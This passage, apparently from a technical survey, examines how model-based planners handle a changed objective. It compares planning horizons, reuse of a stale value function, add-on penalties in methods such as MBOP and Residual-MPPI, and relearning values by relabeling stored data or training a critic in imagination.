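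A sampling planner avoids exponential growth in computation by fixing the number of sequences it tries, but it then searches long plans less thoroughly. For a robot with six motors, a five-step plan consists of 30 numbers, while a 459-step plan consists of 2,754. If the planner still draws 512 sequences per round, it covers far less of the longer plan's possibilities. Gradient-based planners can also get stuck in local minima, and Jordana and colleagues observe that this becomes more likely for their solver as the horizon grows.

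When the reward lies beyond the horizon and there is no terminal value, every plan scores zero, as in the corridor with H below 12, and better search doesn't help. The horizon has to reach the reward, or the user has to supply some measure of progress towards it.

The best horizon can also vary within one task. Bøhn and colleagues trained a policy to choose the horizon, between 1 and 50 steps, from the current state. In one of their two tasks, a vehicle had to follow a path around obstacles whose predicted positions became less certain with distance. They point out that a short or medium horizon may work better in such situations, because the later steps of a long plan are based on poor information.

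### Model error against value error

In the bound from Sikchi and colleagues, the value's part, γ^H ε, shrinks as the horizon grows, while the model's part, C, tends to grow. They define C as follows:

C = R_max Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} γ^t t ε_m + γ^H H ε_m V_max

Here ε_m is the model's error in a single step, measured as the largest difference between the predicted and true probability of any event. R_max is the largest reward and V_max the largest terminal value. Each simulated step can add ε_m to the error in the predicted state, so after t steps the probabilities can be wrong by tε_m. The first part of C applies this error to the reward of each step, and the second part applies it to the terminal value, which the planner may evaluate at the wrong state.

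Without discounting, and with rewards of at most 1, the first part is H(H−1)/2 times the one-step error, so it rises from 10 times that error at H = 5 to 1,225 times at H = 50. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) derives a limit of the same form.

The table gives C + γ^H ε for a model with ε_m = 0.001, γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and V_max = 100. A stale value function might have an error of 50, and a freshly trained one an error of 5.

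| Horizon H | Model part C | Total with ε = 50 | Total with ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 49.6 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 48.0 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 1.80 | 42.7 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 6.28 | 24.6 | 8.1 |
| 500 | 9.84 | 10.2 | 9.9 |

With the stale value, a longer horizon reduces the total all the way down the table. With the fresh value, it increases the total. The turning point has a simple form when V_max = R_max/(1−γ), as it does here. A longer horizon helps if

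ε > γ R_max ε_m/(1−γ)²

which is 9.9 in the example. So a change of objective can reverse the choice of horizon even though the model is exactly as accurate as before. A horizon of 3 or 5 that suited a well-trained critic may be much too short once that critic is out of date.

This comparison uses the factor 2/(1−γ), which is the safe choice for an agent that replans at every step. With Sikchi and colleagues' factor, 2/(1−γ^H), the growth in C cancels exactly and the model part is 19,800ε_m at every horizon, so a longer horizon never worsens their bound unless the search gets worse. They compare H steps of lookahead with one step and conclude that more lookahead helps when value errors outweigh model errors.

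The table shows a trend but doesn't predict the actual loss, because the full bound again exceeds the largest possible loss at every horizon. The model's large errors may also be confined to states that a real planner never visits, or they may be exactly where the new objective leads it.

### A robot arm with a learned value

Jordana and colleagues measured how far a longer horizon makes up for an imperfect value function, using a simulated KUKA arm with six moving joints. The cost function penalised distance from a target, joint speed and torque. For reference, they approximated the ideal controller by planning 200 steps ahead.

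They then ran 1,000 simulations from random starting positions at each of several horizons, using a learned value as the terminal cost. The gap to the ideal controller narrowed as the horizon grew. To check whether their training method had caused the remaining errors, they trained a second network directly on 100,000 trajectories from the reference controller. A longer horizon improved the results with that network too, so even a value fitted to nearly perfect data had errors that planning further ahead could correct.

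The researchers also tested a real arm, which had to move back and forth between two points with a thin rod in between. The planner looked ten steps, or half a second, ahead. With the learned value, the arm went over the rod and reached the target. With no terminal cost, it tried to go underneath and got stuck. The path over the rod initially had a higher cost because lifting the arm required more speed and torque, so the planner did not choose it when it looked only half a second ahead and had no terminal value.

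These results support lengthening the horizon more than they support dropping the value. They do not show how well a longer horizon corrects a stale value, because the learned values here were trained for the same cost that the planner minimised.

Another test came closer to a changed situation by using a rod orientation outside the training range. The value no longer reliably guided the arm around the rod, but the planner still enforced the collision limits. A planner can therefore respect a new restriction within its simulated steps even when its terminal value has become unreliable, though it may fail to finish the task.

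### The truck study

Hamze and colleagues argue instead that designers should improve the terminal cost and keep the horizon short. They simulated a truck driving on a three-lane motorway among vehicles that reacted to it. The controller searched every combination on a grid of speeds, lanes and actions, so differences between horizons did not come from random sampling. They ran each setting for 100 episodes with noisy observations.

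| Steps ahead | No terminal cost: cost per step | No terminal cost: collisions | Learned terminal cost: cost per step | Learned terminal cost: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234,519 | 86% | 1,475 | 0% |
| 2 | 1,769 | 0% | 585 | 0% |
| 3 | 830 | 0% | 329 | 0% |
| 4 | 1,259 | 0% | 979 | 0% |
| 5 | 754 | 0% | 1,872 | 1% |

When planning one step ahead, the controller was usable with the learned terminal cost but usually crashed without it. Planning two steps ahead also eliminated the collisions, without any learned value. At five steps, the controller with no terminal cost did better than the one with it.

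Hamze and colleagues emphasise that planning three steps ahead with the learned terminal cost gave a lower average cost (329) than planning five steps ahead without a terminal cost (754). But costs varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 1,488 and 2,019. If the episodes are independent, the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain it. The order also reversed when the researchers removed the noise. Planning three steps ahead with the learned terminal cost then gave an average cost of 1,015 and collisions in 1 per cent of episodes, while planning five steps ahead without a terminal cost gave an average of 448 and no collisions.

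Each step lasted 0.2 seconds, so even the longest plan covered only one second. The study shows that a good terminal cost is very valuable at the shortest horizons. It doesn't test the long horizons proposed in this section, or a terminal cost trained for a different objective.

The researchers also tried a terminal cost that requires no learned value. From the end of each plan, they simulated a simple driving rule for 10 or 20 more steps and added up the costs. This estimate would adjust automatically to a new objective. With one planning step and ten simulated steps, it reduced collisions from 86 to 39 per cent. But with three to five planning steps, it did worse than no terminal cost, and extending the simulation to 20 steps generally increased collisions. The simple rule ignored lane changes by other vehicles, so simulating more steps added more mistakes.

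### Planning from a pretrained model

*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) is the closest test of this view with a learned model. The benchmark has twelve tasks for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. An agent first explores for up to 2 million frames without task reward, then has 100,000 frames to learn a task.

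For the planning experiment, the agents explored with Plan2Explore, which rewards an agent for reaching states where several models disagree about what will happen next. While exploring, they learned a world model from camera images. The researchers departed from the benchmark's rules by training a reward predictor for each task on the exploration data, but they kept this training separate so that the task reward affected neither the exploration nor the world model.

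The planner then had to solve each task using the model and the reward predictor, without a critic or a learned policy. It drew 1,000 action sequences in each round of its search and simulated 15 steps ahead. Rajeswar and colleagues describe the results as generally weak. The planner did better overall than an agent trained from scratch for 100,000 frames, but that is a low standard, since such an agent reached 28 per cent of the score of one trained for 2 million frames on the main benchmark.

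The same planner usually improved a great deal after 100,000 frames of finetuning on the task. It still had no critic, so the improvement must have come from a better model and reward predictor. The original model also tended to do worse relative to the finetuned one where finetuning had changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of −0.62. Exploration had evidently left gaps in the model that mattered for the tasks.

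Even after finetuning, the planner generally did worse than agents with a learned policy and critic. The researchers suggest that a learned policy and critic matter especially for the four-legged robot, which has more motors to control and so a larger space of plans to search.

The experiment therefore only partly supports the argument for a task-independent model. Planning with a new reward worked to some extent without retraining, but the model's training data did not cover enough of what the tasks required. The experiment is also a weak test of long horizons, because 15 steps is still short when there is no terminal value. With γ = 0.99, rewards after step 15 would carry 86 per cent of the total weight.

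Another result from the same paper supports dropping the old critic. During exploration, the critic learned to predict the exploration reward, so it was stale once a real task began. Across the exploration methods the researchers tried, finetuning from this critic gave systematically worse results than starting with a new one. They attribute this to the mismatch between the exploration reward and the task reward. Their final method always discards the critic, but it then trains a new one instead of planning without any.

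### New goals without a learned value

More recent world models often have no critic to discard. *LaLa-World* (2026) describes a shift from models that predict rewards and values, such as MuZero's and TD-MPC's, to models that predict only future states. The user specifies the task with an image of the desired result. The planner encodes this image the same way it encodes observations, and looks for actions that bring the predicted state close to the encoded image.

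LeWM is a world model trained on recorded images and actions, without rewards. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) describes a planner that uses LeWM to simulate five blocks of five actions each, then scores each plan by the squared distance between its final predicted state and the encoded goal image. Changing the goal changes this distance immediately, without making anything in the model stale.

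The distance to the goal image still acts as a terminal value, because it estimates how much remains to be done after the last simulated step. Unlike the old value, which was learned for one objective, the planner's distance is computed afresh for each goal. It is only useful if a smaller distance means real progress. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) points out that a planner can otherwise get trapped when it has to move away from the goal before reaching it, much as the robot arm got stuck below the rod. Extending the plan compounds the model's errors and makes the search exponentially larger. The paper instead proposes planning at several timescales, with one model predicting over longer intervals than another.

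*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the goal image with a written instruction. The model predicts the result of each candidate action in a space shared by video and language, and the planner picks the action whose predicted result best matches the instruction. The planner solved 87 per cent of 288 simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions and scenes, while ten finetuned models that map images and instructions directly to actions averaged 22 per cent. In a more realistic simulation, it completed all 70 trials, and one of the direct models completed 37. These are strong results for planning to new goals without a learned value. They don't show whether a correct value would have helped, because the planner wasn't compared with a version that used one.

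Changes in the environment cause more trouble than new goals. *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) tested three world models of this kind after altering the images, the objects or the physics. The planners simulated five actions, executed one and replanned up to 30 times. Updating the model's predictions during the task raised success by an average of 6.9 percentage points over leaving the model unchanged. The paper's own method, which also adjusted the model so that the planner's candidate plans came closer to the goal, raised success by 13.5 points. In one navigation task, though, both kinds of update reduced success under altered images. Removing the critic therefore removes one source of error but makes the planner depend more on its model.

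Goal images and instructions also cover only part of what a user may want. They suit tasks such as putting an object in a certain place, but not objectives that must score every step, such as walking quickly while using little energy. For those, the planner needs a reward predictor that works with its existing model. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, warn that learned world models generally depend on the task they were trained for. Their model keeps explicit symbols separate from the rest of its state and predicts rewards from those symbols alone. A user can then supply a new reward function without collecting more experience, as long as it refers only to things the symbols describe.

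## The case for keeping the old value and adding the new objective

Dropping the old value removes its errors, but also everything in it that is still correct, which is often most of it. A user who asks a walking robot to save energy, keep its body low or stay off the grass still wants it to walk, and the old critic's estimates of which postures end in a fall are as useful as before. Such requests are add-on objectives, which keep the old reward and add a new reward or penalty to it. Zhan, Zhu and Xu (2021), in *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning*, note that industrial controllers often need this flexibility, for example when a device changes or a safety limit is introduced.

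### How the new value splits

Write the new reward as r_new = r_old + g, where g is the add-on and is negative for a penalty. Let π_old be the policy whose value the old critic estimates, and let G_old(s) be the discounted sum of g that an agent collects by following π_old from state s. Under the new objective, π_old is worth V_old + G_old, and the best new policy is worth at least as much:

V_new(s) ≥ V_old(s) + G_old(s)

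If V_old is optimal for the old reward, V_new also has an upper limit. No policy can collect more than V_old from the old reward or more than G_best from the add-on, where G_best is the value of optimizing the add-on alone. So V_new is at most V_old + G_best. If the add-on is a penalty, G_best is at most zero, so V_old never underestimates V_new, and V_old + G_old never overestimates it.

A planner can add g to each simulated step and keep V_old at the end of the plan. If the agent follows π_old afterwards, the plan's score is correct except that it omits γ^H G_old(s_H), the discounted value of g beyond the horizon.

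Like any error in the terminal value, this omission matters only if G_old differs between reachable end states. Omitting an energy penalty that is the same wherever the robot walks is harmless, but omitting a penalty for a particular place, such as a patch of wet floor, can make the planner choose a worse path.

### A penalty beyond the horizon

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The old route gives a reward of 10 at its end, and a detour gives a reward of 8. There is no discounting. The user then adds a penalty of 5 to the fifth step of the old route. That route is one-way, so an agent on it cannot stop or turn back.

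With H = 3, the old route scores 10, because the three simulated steps contain no penalty and the old value is still 10. The detour scores 8. The agent takes the old route, and the penalty appears in its plans two steps later, when it is too late to avoid it. The agent ends with 5 instead of 8. With H = 5, the planner would have scored the old route at 5 and taken the detour.

A heavier penalty doesn't help the planner with H = 3. Even a penalty of 5,000 leaves the scores at the fork at 10 and 8.

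The outcome is worse if the agent can stop. The old value just before the penalty is still 10, so at any horizon, waiting there scores higher than continuing or taking the detour. The agent waits forever and earns nothing, as it did beside exit 1 in the corridor.

### Repairing the old value

The easy remedy is to estimate G_old and add it to V_old. The repaired value is 10 − 5 = 5 at the start of the old route and 8 at the start of the detour, so one step of lookahead is enough to choose correctly. The repaired value at the fork is 5 rather than the true 8, because the old policy would take the old route. This error is harmless here because the planner uses values only at the end of its plans.

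The repair also guarantees that, with an accurate model and a thorough search, the planner does at least as well under the new objective as the old policy would, at any horizon. V_old + G_old is the old policy's actual value under the new objective, so at every state one step of lookahead finds a value at least that high. When a terminal value has this property, the planner's return can't fall below it.

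The stale planner has no such protection. In the corridor, where the reward at exit 1 fell from 4 to 1, it earned nothing at horizons up to 33, although the old policy earned 0.72. The add-on is −3 at exit 1, which reduces the value of a square d steps from that exit from 4γ^{d−1} to γ^{d−1}. With the repaired value, a planner that starts in the middle earns 0.72 at horizons below 12. At horizons of 12 or more, it finds exit 2 and earns 1.43.

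Estimating G_old is a regression problem with a fixed policy. Zhan and colleagues fit the value of the policy behind their data with a method called fitted Q evaluation, and use it as the terminal value of their planner. They apply it to the original reward, but it would work for an add-on as well:

1. Compute g for every stored transition.
2. Train a network to predict g plus γ times the network's previous estimate for the next state and the action π_old takes there.
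3. Repeat until the estimates settle, then average over the old policy's actions to get G_old(s).

Adding the new objective to the old value takes less computation than fully recomputing the value, because no step searches for better actions. However, the stored data must cover the places where the new objective applies, and the sum is a lower bound only if the old critic was accurate, since the repair does not correct an overoptimistic critic.

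### MBOP

Argenson and Dulac-Arnold (2020), in *Model-Based Offline Planning*, built a planner that keeps the old value and adds new objectives at run time. Their method, MBOP, learns from the logs of an existing controller and never practises on the real system. It has three learned parts, each an ensemble of several networks:

- a model that predicts the next state and the reward of one step;
- a policy prior that imitates the logged actions, given the state and the previous action;
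- a value function that predicts the return over a fixed number of further steps.

At each decision, the planner generates candidate sequences by adding noise to the prior's actions and mixing them with the previous plan. It then averages the candidates, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with its score. To add an objective, the user supplies a function that scores states, and the weight of candidate n becomes proportional to

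exp(κ R_n + κ_obj R′_n)

R_n is the predicted old reward of the simulated steps plus the old value at the end. R′_n sums the new objective over the simulated steps only. MBOP therefore leaves out the add-on's value beyond the horizon, which is the term that the split isolates. Its value function comes from plain regression on logged returns, so fitting a second one to the add-on would be easy, but Argenson and Dulac-Arnold didn't try it.

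"Model-Based Offline Planning" (MBOP) tests two kinds of change to the objective. The first keeps the old reward and adds a constraint as a penalty. In Cartpole, where a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, the penalty kept the cart on one half of its track while the return stayed above 750. In Walker, a two-legged robot had to hold its torso below a certain height, and it did so nearly 80 per cent of the time with a reward of 730. Without the constraint, MBOP scored between 775 and 909 on this task when it had at least 50,000 data points.

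The planner could therefore still do the old task after the change, but 80 per cent compliance is poor for a limit that matters for safety. Position and height also appear in the next few simulated steps, which made the tests easier because little of the penalty fell beyond the planning horizon.

The second kind of change set κ to zero, which drops the old reward. A four-legged robot had to move forwards, backwards, left or right. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold report that the new goal significantly influenced the robot's direction, but that the old prior and value function still biased it forwards. In their formula, κ = 0 also removes the value function from the weights, so the prior is the more likely cause, because every candidate starts from the prior's outputs whatever the weights are. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold propose versions of the prior and the value function that take the goal as an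 input.

Ablations on Walker, with the original reward, give an idea of what a user would lose by throwing these parts away:

| Data points | Full MBOP | No value function | No policy prior | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 775 | 723 | 87 | 59 |
| 5,000,000 | 909 | 834 | 784 | 620 |

With little data, nearly all the performance comes from the prior and a modest part comes from the value function. This supports keeping the old prior and value function for a task that still matters, but mainly because of the prior.

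### A weighted sum with diffusion models

*Diffusion Model Predictive Control* builds on MBOP and replaces its one-step networks with diffusion models, which generate a whole sequence at once by gradually removing noise. Its planner, D-MPC, draws 64 action sequences of 32 steps and predicts where each would lead. It scores each sequence by the weighted sum κJ + κ̃J̃, where J is the predicted return under the old objective, including rewards after the plan ends, and J̃ is the average new reward over the 32 steps. It then executes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence.

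The experiments with new rewards don't test this sum because they set κ to zero. In one of them, a two-legged walker that started at a height of 1.25 received a reward for keeping its body near a target height. With a target of 1.2, it balanced for a long time. With a target of 0.9, it lowered its torso but leaned too far forward, which ended the episode early. With a target of 1.4, which it could reach only for an instant, it jumped three times and fell over.

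These are single example episodes, but the falls suggest a drawback of dropping the old objective. The old return included a penalty of 100 for falling, while the height reward did not account for falls beyond the simulated steps. A positive κ would have kept that penalty in the score, but it is unknown whether this would have prevented the falls.

### The old policy in place of the old reward

A user may have a trained policy but neither its reward function nor its critic. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Residual-MPPI*, show that the policy alone can be enough. Their method applies to maximum-entropy policies, which choose actions at random with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value:

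π_old(a|s) = exp((Q_old(s, a) − V_old(s))/α)

Here α sets how random the policy is, and the values include a bonus for randomness. In a deterministic environment, Q_old(s, a) equals r_old(s, a) + γV_old(s′). Taking logarithms gives

α log π_old(a|s) = r_old(s, a) + γV_old(s′) − V_old(s)

The right-hand side is the old reward plus a shaping bonus, with V_old as the potential. Over a plan, the bonus cancels except at the two ends:

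α Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} γ^t log π_old(a_t|s_t) = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} γ^t r_old(s_t, a_t) + γ^H V_old(s_H) − V_old(s_0)

The last term is the same for every plan, so ranking plans by their log-likelihood under the old policy gives the same order as ranking them by the old rewards plus the old terminal value. Wang and colleagues prove the undiscounted version. Their planner, Residual-MPPI, sums g + ω′ log π_old over the simulated steps, where ω′ is the weight on the old task.

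This is the same approach as keeping the old value, and it has the same gap because it omits the added objective after step H. The paper lists the lack of a terminal value among its limitations and suggests learning one from new data. The equality is also only approximate in the experiments, because the old policies were trained with γ = 0.99 and the planner used γ = 0.9.

### Old critic against no critic

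Wang and colleagues' comparison is the most direct test of this view because it also includes planners with access to the old reward or the old critic. They used four simulated bodies. The add-on penalised the angle of one joint in HalfCheetah and Swimmer, rewarded height in Hopper, and rewarded sideways movement in Ant, whose old task was to move forwards. The planners simulated 2 to 8 steps. Every method except the old policy itself and the newly trained agent sampled its candidates around the old policy. The table gives the average total reward (old task plus add-on) over 500 episodes.

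| What scores the plan | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (old policy acts alone) | 1,001 | −245 | 7,253 | 6,334 |
| Old reward and add-on, no terminal value | 1,850 | −149 | 6,121 | 5,161 |
| Old reward and add-on, old critic at the end | 1,761 | −206 | 7,244 | 6,437 |
| Add-on only | 1,940 | −59 | 7,367 | 6,104 |
| Add-on and old policy's log-likelihood (Residual-MPPI) | 1,936 | −60 | 7,363 | 6,847 |
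| Nothing (new agent trained on the full task) | 2,150 | −4 | 7,825 | 7,409 |

The second and third rows differ only in the terminal value. Keeping the old critic helped a lot in Hopper and Ant and hurt in HalfCheetah and Swimmer. In Hopper and Ant, a fall ends the episode, so the old critic probably helped by giving low values to states that lead to a fall. In HalfCheetah and Swimmer, it drew the planner back towards the old joint angles. In Swimmer, the planner scored higher on the old task with the critic than without it (335 against 293), but lost more to the add-on penalty (541 against 442).

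Residual-MPPI beat the planner with the old critic on all four bodies, which seems odd because the two scores are closely related. The weights probably explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues chose the weight ω′ separately for each body, with values as low as one ten-millionth. On three of the four bodies, Residual-MPPI did no better than the planner that scored only the add-on and relied on sampling near the old policy. The log-likelihood clearly helped only in Ant.

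It mattered far more in a harder task. GT Sophy is a racing agent that has beaten the best human players of the game Gran Turismo Sport. It often cuts across the grass, so Wang and colleagues added a large penalty for leaving the course. They had only its policy network, so they could not run a test with the old critic.

| Driver | Lap time (seconds) | Steps off course per lap |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy | 117.8 | 93.1 |
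| Residual-MPPI | 123.3 | 9.0 |
| Residual-MPPI, model updated during driving | 122.9 | 4.4 |
| Policy retrained with the add-on, over 80,000 laps | 130.0 | 0.9 |

The planner planned 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds, ahead. When it scored only the penalty, or had a reward for racing but no information about what came after the plan, the car left the track at the first corner and never finished a lap. When the score included the old policy's log-likelihood, the car lost about 4 per cent of its speed and avoided 95 per cent of its off-course steps. This is the best evidence for the view. The old task was long and difficult, the added penalty was local, and the old policy carried information that a short plan could not replace.

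### Adding objectives to a walking robot

Huang, Balim and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, keep the old behaviour in another form, a diffusion model trained on recordings of a walking controller. The model generates 11 steps of states and actions together, which cover 0.22 seconds at 50 steps per second. While the model removes noise from a plan, the planner adjusts the plan towards higher reward and moves any forbidden value back into the permitted range. The planner then ranks several finished plans and executes the best.

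The method aims to sample each permitted plan with probability proportional to p(plan) × exp(λR(plan)), where p is the learned model and R is the new objective. The logarithm of this expression is log p + λR, which again adds the weighted new objective to the log-likelihood of the old behaviour. The planner's objective contains no terminal value.

In simulation, Huang and colleagues required the robot to keep its speed tracking within 97 per cent of the original level. With 100 candidate plans and reward guidance, the energy penalty fell from 0.774 to 0.482 and the penalty for joint speed from 0.969 to 0.684. Directly enforcing a limit on joint speed reduced the joint-speed penalty to 0.553.

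They then ran the planner on a real four-legged robot:

- An energy objective reduced battery use by 20 per cent at a walking speed of 0.6 metres per second.
- A height objective lowered the body from 25 to 18 centimetres. The training data included walking at both heights but no transition between them.
- A balance objective helped the robot withstand blows from a swinging 3.8-kilogram weight. Its success rate rose from 0.6 to 0.9 at the hardest setting, and from 0.8 to 1.0 at the middle one.

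The robot learned to walk once and then handled several added objectives without retraining, which supports this view. But each of these objectives depends on the robot's current posture and motion, so 0.22 seconds is enough to judge them. Huang and colleagues say they studied only simple constraints and leave those that vary over time or between tasks to future work.

### Choosing the weights

If the user states the add-on in the same units as the old reward, both should in principle have a weight of 1, but MBOP and D-MPC count them over different horizons. Both planners count the old reward beyond the end of the plan, MBOP for a fixed number of further steps, but count the add-on only within the plan. For a steady penalty with γ = 0.99 and H = 5, the plan includes only 4.9 per cent of the discounted total, so the penalty would need about 20 times the weight to count in full.

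D-MPC also averages the new reward instead of summing it. In the walker experiments, the new reward was at most 5 per step, roughly the same maximum as the old one. J̃ could therefore never exceed 5, while J could approach 500 at γ = 0.99. With equal weights, the old objective would have far outweighed the new one. To give each simulated step the same weight under both objectives, κ̃ would have to be about 32 times κ.

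The ratio of MBOP's two weights sets the trade-off between the objectives, and their size sets how strongly the planner favours the best candidates. Doubling both doesn't change the trade-off, but it concentrates the average on fewer plans. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold simply looked for a reasonable combination of weights.

Tuning the weight by trial like this can make up for much of the penalty left out beyond the horizon, as long as the first few steps are typical of what follows. When the penalty lies entirely beyond the horizon, as at the fork, the weight multiplies zero, so changing it has no effect.

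Putting too little weight on the old task also does harm. When Wang and colleagues lowered ω′ in Ant, the robot's add-on reward rose but its total reward fell. In the racing game, setting ω′ too low led to slower laps and more off-course steps, so performance didn't improve even on the new objective.

A penalty also discourages breaking a rule but doesn't forbid it. At the fork with H = 5, the old route still scores higher under any penalty below 2, so the agent takes it despite the penalty. A user who wants a firm limit has to remove the plans that break it, or correct them as Huang and colleagues do. Either method still depends on the model's predictions and covers only the simulated steps.

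### When the objectives conflict

The gap between the lower and upper limits on V_new is G_best − G_old, the extra add-on reward an agent could collect by giving up the old behaviour. When the old policy already does reasonably well on the add-on, the gap is small and the repaired value is close to correct. When the two objectives conflict, the gap is large and the limits provide little information about V_new.

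Any change of reward can be written as an added term. In the extreme case, where r_old is reversed to −r_old, the added term is g = −2r_old. For the robot that must now walk backwards, the repair produces the negated old value, which made the robot fall over. This value function assigns −100 to standing upright, although the true value is 100 and the upper limit is 300. The guarantee is of little use here, although it still holds because falling over scores better than walking forwards would.

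The conflict is milder in Ant. The agent trained from scratch on the full task earned 3,100 of the old reward, about half of the old policy's 6,177, and 4,308 from moving sideways. Residual-MPPI kept 5,985 of the old reward but earned only 862 from moving sideways. It made up about half of the difference in total reward between the old policy and the newly trained agent. In HalfCheetah, where the robot could hold its leg differently and still run almost as fast, Residual-MPPI made up about 80 per cent of the difference. In Hopper, where the newly trained agent also gave up some of the old reward to jump higher, it made up only about 20 per cent.

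## The case for relearning the value before relying on it

When the old and new objectives conflict, adding a correction to the old value can leave it far from V_new, the value the planner should use. The agent can instead learn V_new, sometimes without new experience. The recorded states, actions and outcomes are still accurate after the objective changes, so if a program can compute the new reward from them, the agent can train on all its data from the old task. An accurate dynamics model can add simulated data using only computing time.

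Relearning also handles changes for which no correction formula exists, and the result is worth a lot to a short-sighted planner. In the corridor with two exits, one step of lookahead was enough with the correct terminal value. Most relearning methods build on the Bellman backup, which replaces a state's value with the best sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state:

V(s) ← max_a [r_new(s, a) + γV(s′)]

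Reiter and colleagues point out that repeating such backups leads to the optimal value from any starting function, as long as γ is below 1. Relearning can therefore start from a stale value, though this is not always a good place to start.

### Relabeling stored transitions

Value relabeling can start with the replay buffer, where each entry holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

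1. For every entry, compute r_new(s, a) and overwrite the old reward. If the new objective changes what counts as a failure, correct the markers for the end of an episode too.
2. Start the critic either as a copy of the old one or as a fresh network.
3. For a batch of entries, compute the target r_new(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′), taking the maximum over the next action a′. For continuous actions such as motor commands, a policy that trains alongside the critic supplies a′.
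4. Move Q(s, a) towards the target, and repeat with new batches until the estimates settle.

The repair V_old + G_old used the old policy's next action in its target. Relearning uses the maximum over next actions instead, so the critic can assign credit to behaviour that the old policy never showed. Each target contains only one recorded step, so it doesn't matter which policy chose the action in that step.

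The learned value function most needs to be accurate at the states where the planner's plans end. In *TD-CD-MPPI*, Crestaz, de Matteis and colleagues (2025) built a training set from such states for a four-legged robot. They sampled many plans in a simulator, collected the states where the plans ended, planned onwards from those states, and fitted a value function to the resulting transitions. With this value function, the robot reached about the same reward with 8 steps of planning as the original planner did with 16, and each decision took 7 milliseconds instead of 15.3.

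Crestaz and colleagues later used the same value on stairs and slopes without changing the objective. Their method learns the value of the behaviour in the data, so after a change of objective the user would have to repeat the onward planning with the new reward, not just relabel the transitions.

### Why one pass is not enough

The first backup puts one new reward into each state's value, and the rest still comes from the stale value of the next state. Each further backup pushes the stale part one step further into the future, where discounting shrinks it. A backup can also cover H steps at once by using the score of the best H-step plan. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for a family of such updates, each update reduces the largest error to at most γ^H times its previous size.

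The table shows how many sweeps guarantee that the error falls to 1 per cent at γ = 0.99, if each sweep backs up every state exactly.

| Steps per backup H | Share of the error that can remain after one sweep | Sweeps to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 459 |
| 5 | 95.1% | 92 |
| 15 | 86.0% | 31 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 10 |

Longer backups reduce the number of times the network has to fit new targets, and each fit adds some error. They don't shorten the distance that information has to travel, because H times the number of sweeps is always about 460 or slightly more.

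Each exact one-step sweep has the same effect as one more step of planning, so after k sweeps a planner with horizon H makes the same choices as it would with the original stale value and a horizon of H + k. Relearning does this extra planning once, in advance, and stores the result. In the corridor, a planner with H = 5 needs 29 sweeps before it heads for exit 2 from the middle, and after 45 sweeps the value is correct at every square.

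An increase in reward takes fewer sweeps to learn than a decrease. If the reward at exit 2 rises from 2 to 8, the change spreads one square per sweep, and the whole value function is correct after 23 sweeps. If the reward at exit 1 falls from 4 to 1, relearning takes 45 sweeps, because waiting beside the exit still appears to be worth 4γ^k after k sweeps, and this has to shrink below the true value of 1.02. Starting from zero instead of the old value function would reduce this to 23 sweeps, because every estimate would then start too low. The old value function is the better start when most of it is still right, as with a small energy penalty.

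Neural networks usually need far more updates than these sweeps suggest. Many critics compute their targets with a target network, a copy whose weights gradually follow the trained network's. In Crestaz and colleagues' settings, the copy moves a thousandth of the way toward the trained network at each update. Even if the critic fitted every target perfectly, and the copy's outputs moved in proportion to its weights, a uniform error would take about 46,000 updates to fall to 1 per cent of its initial size at their γ of 0.9, and about 460,000 at γ = 0.99.

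Some updates don't reliably reduce the error. Suppose the agent searches h steps ahead to choose its actions, but computes the new value by following those actions for m steps and adding the old value of the state it reaches. Efroni and colleagues show that the error can then grow by a factor of up to γ^m + γ^h, which is about 1.9 for m = h = 5 at γ = 0.99, and they construct an example that reaches this limit. They fix this by replacing the old value with the improved one that the search has already computed for the states one step ahead, which takes almost no extra computation.

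### Training a critic in imagination

Stored transitions show only what the old agent did, whereas a world model can show what a new policy would do. Agents such as Dreamer train a policy, called the actor, and a critic on trajectories that the model imagines. They don't plan when they act, but a planner could use the same critic as its terminal value. After a change of objective, the procedure would be:

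1. Train a new reward predictor, or reward head, on examples with new labels.
2. Draw starting states from the replay buffer, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes, so that every imagined trajectory begins in a situation that really occurred.
3. Let the actor choose actions inside the model for a fixed number of steps, typically 15 according to *DREAMer-VXS* (2025). The new reward head scores each step.
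4. Work backwards from the last state to compute the λ-return, G_t = r_t + γ[(1−λ)V(s_{t+1}) + λG_{t+1}]. A λ near 0 relies mostly on the critic, and a λ near 1 mostly on the imagined rewards.
5. Move the critic towards these returns, adjust the actor to increase them, and go back to step 2.

The current actor chooses the imagined actions, so a return over many steps stops reflecting the old policy once the actor has changed. But the critic still needs many rounds to correct its estimates. With 15 imagined steps, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a uniform error shrinks by only about 10 per cent per round at the starting states, even if the actor stays fixed. Reducing the error to 1 per cent of its original size takes at least 44 rounds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that no closed-form convergence guarantee is available for this kind of training.

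The order of training also matters, because an actor that improves against a stale critic learns to pursue the old objective. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) describes a warm-up in which a new critic learns from real returns, with the actor and the world model fixed, before it guides the actor. With relabeled rewards, the same warm-up would produce the repaired value V_old + G_old, and training in imagination could then improve on that value.

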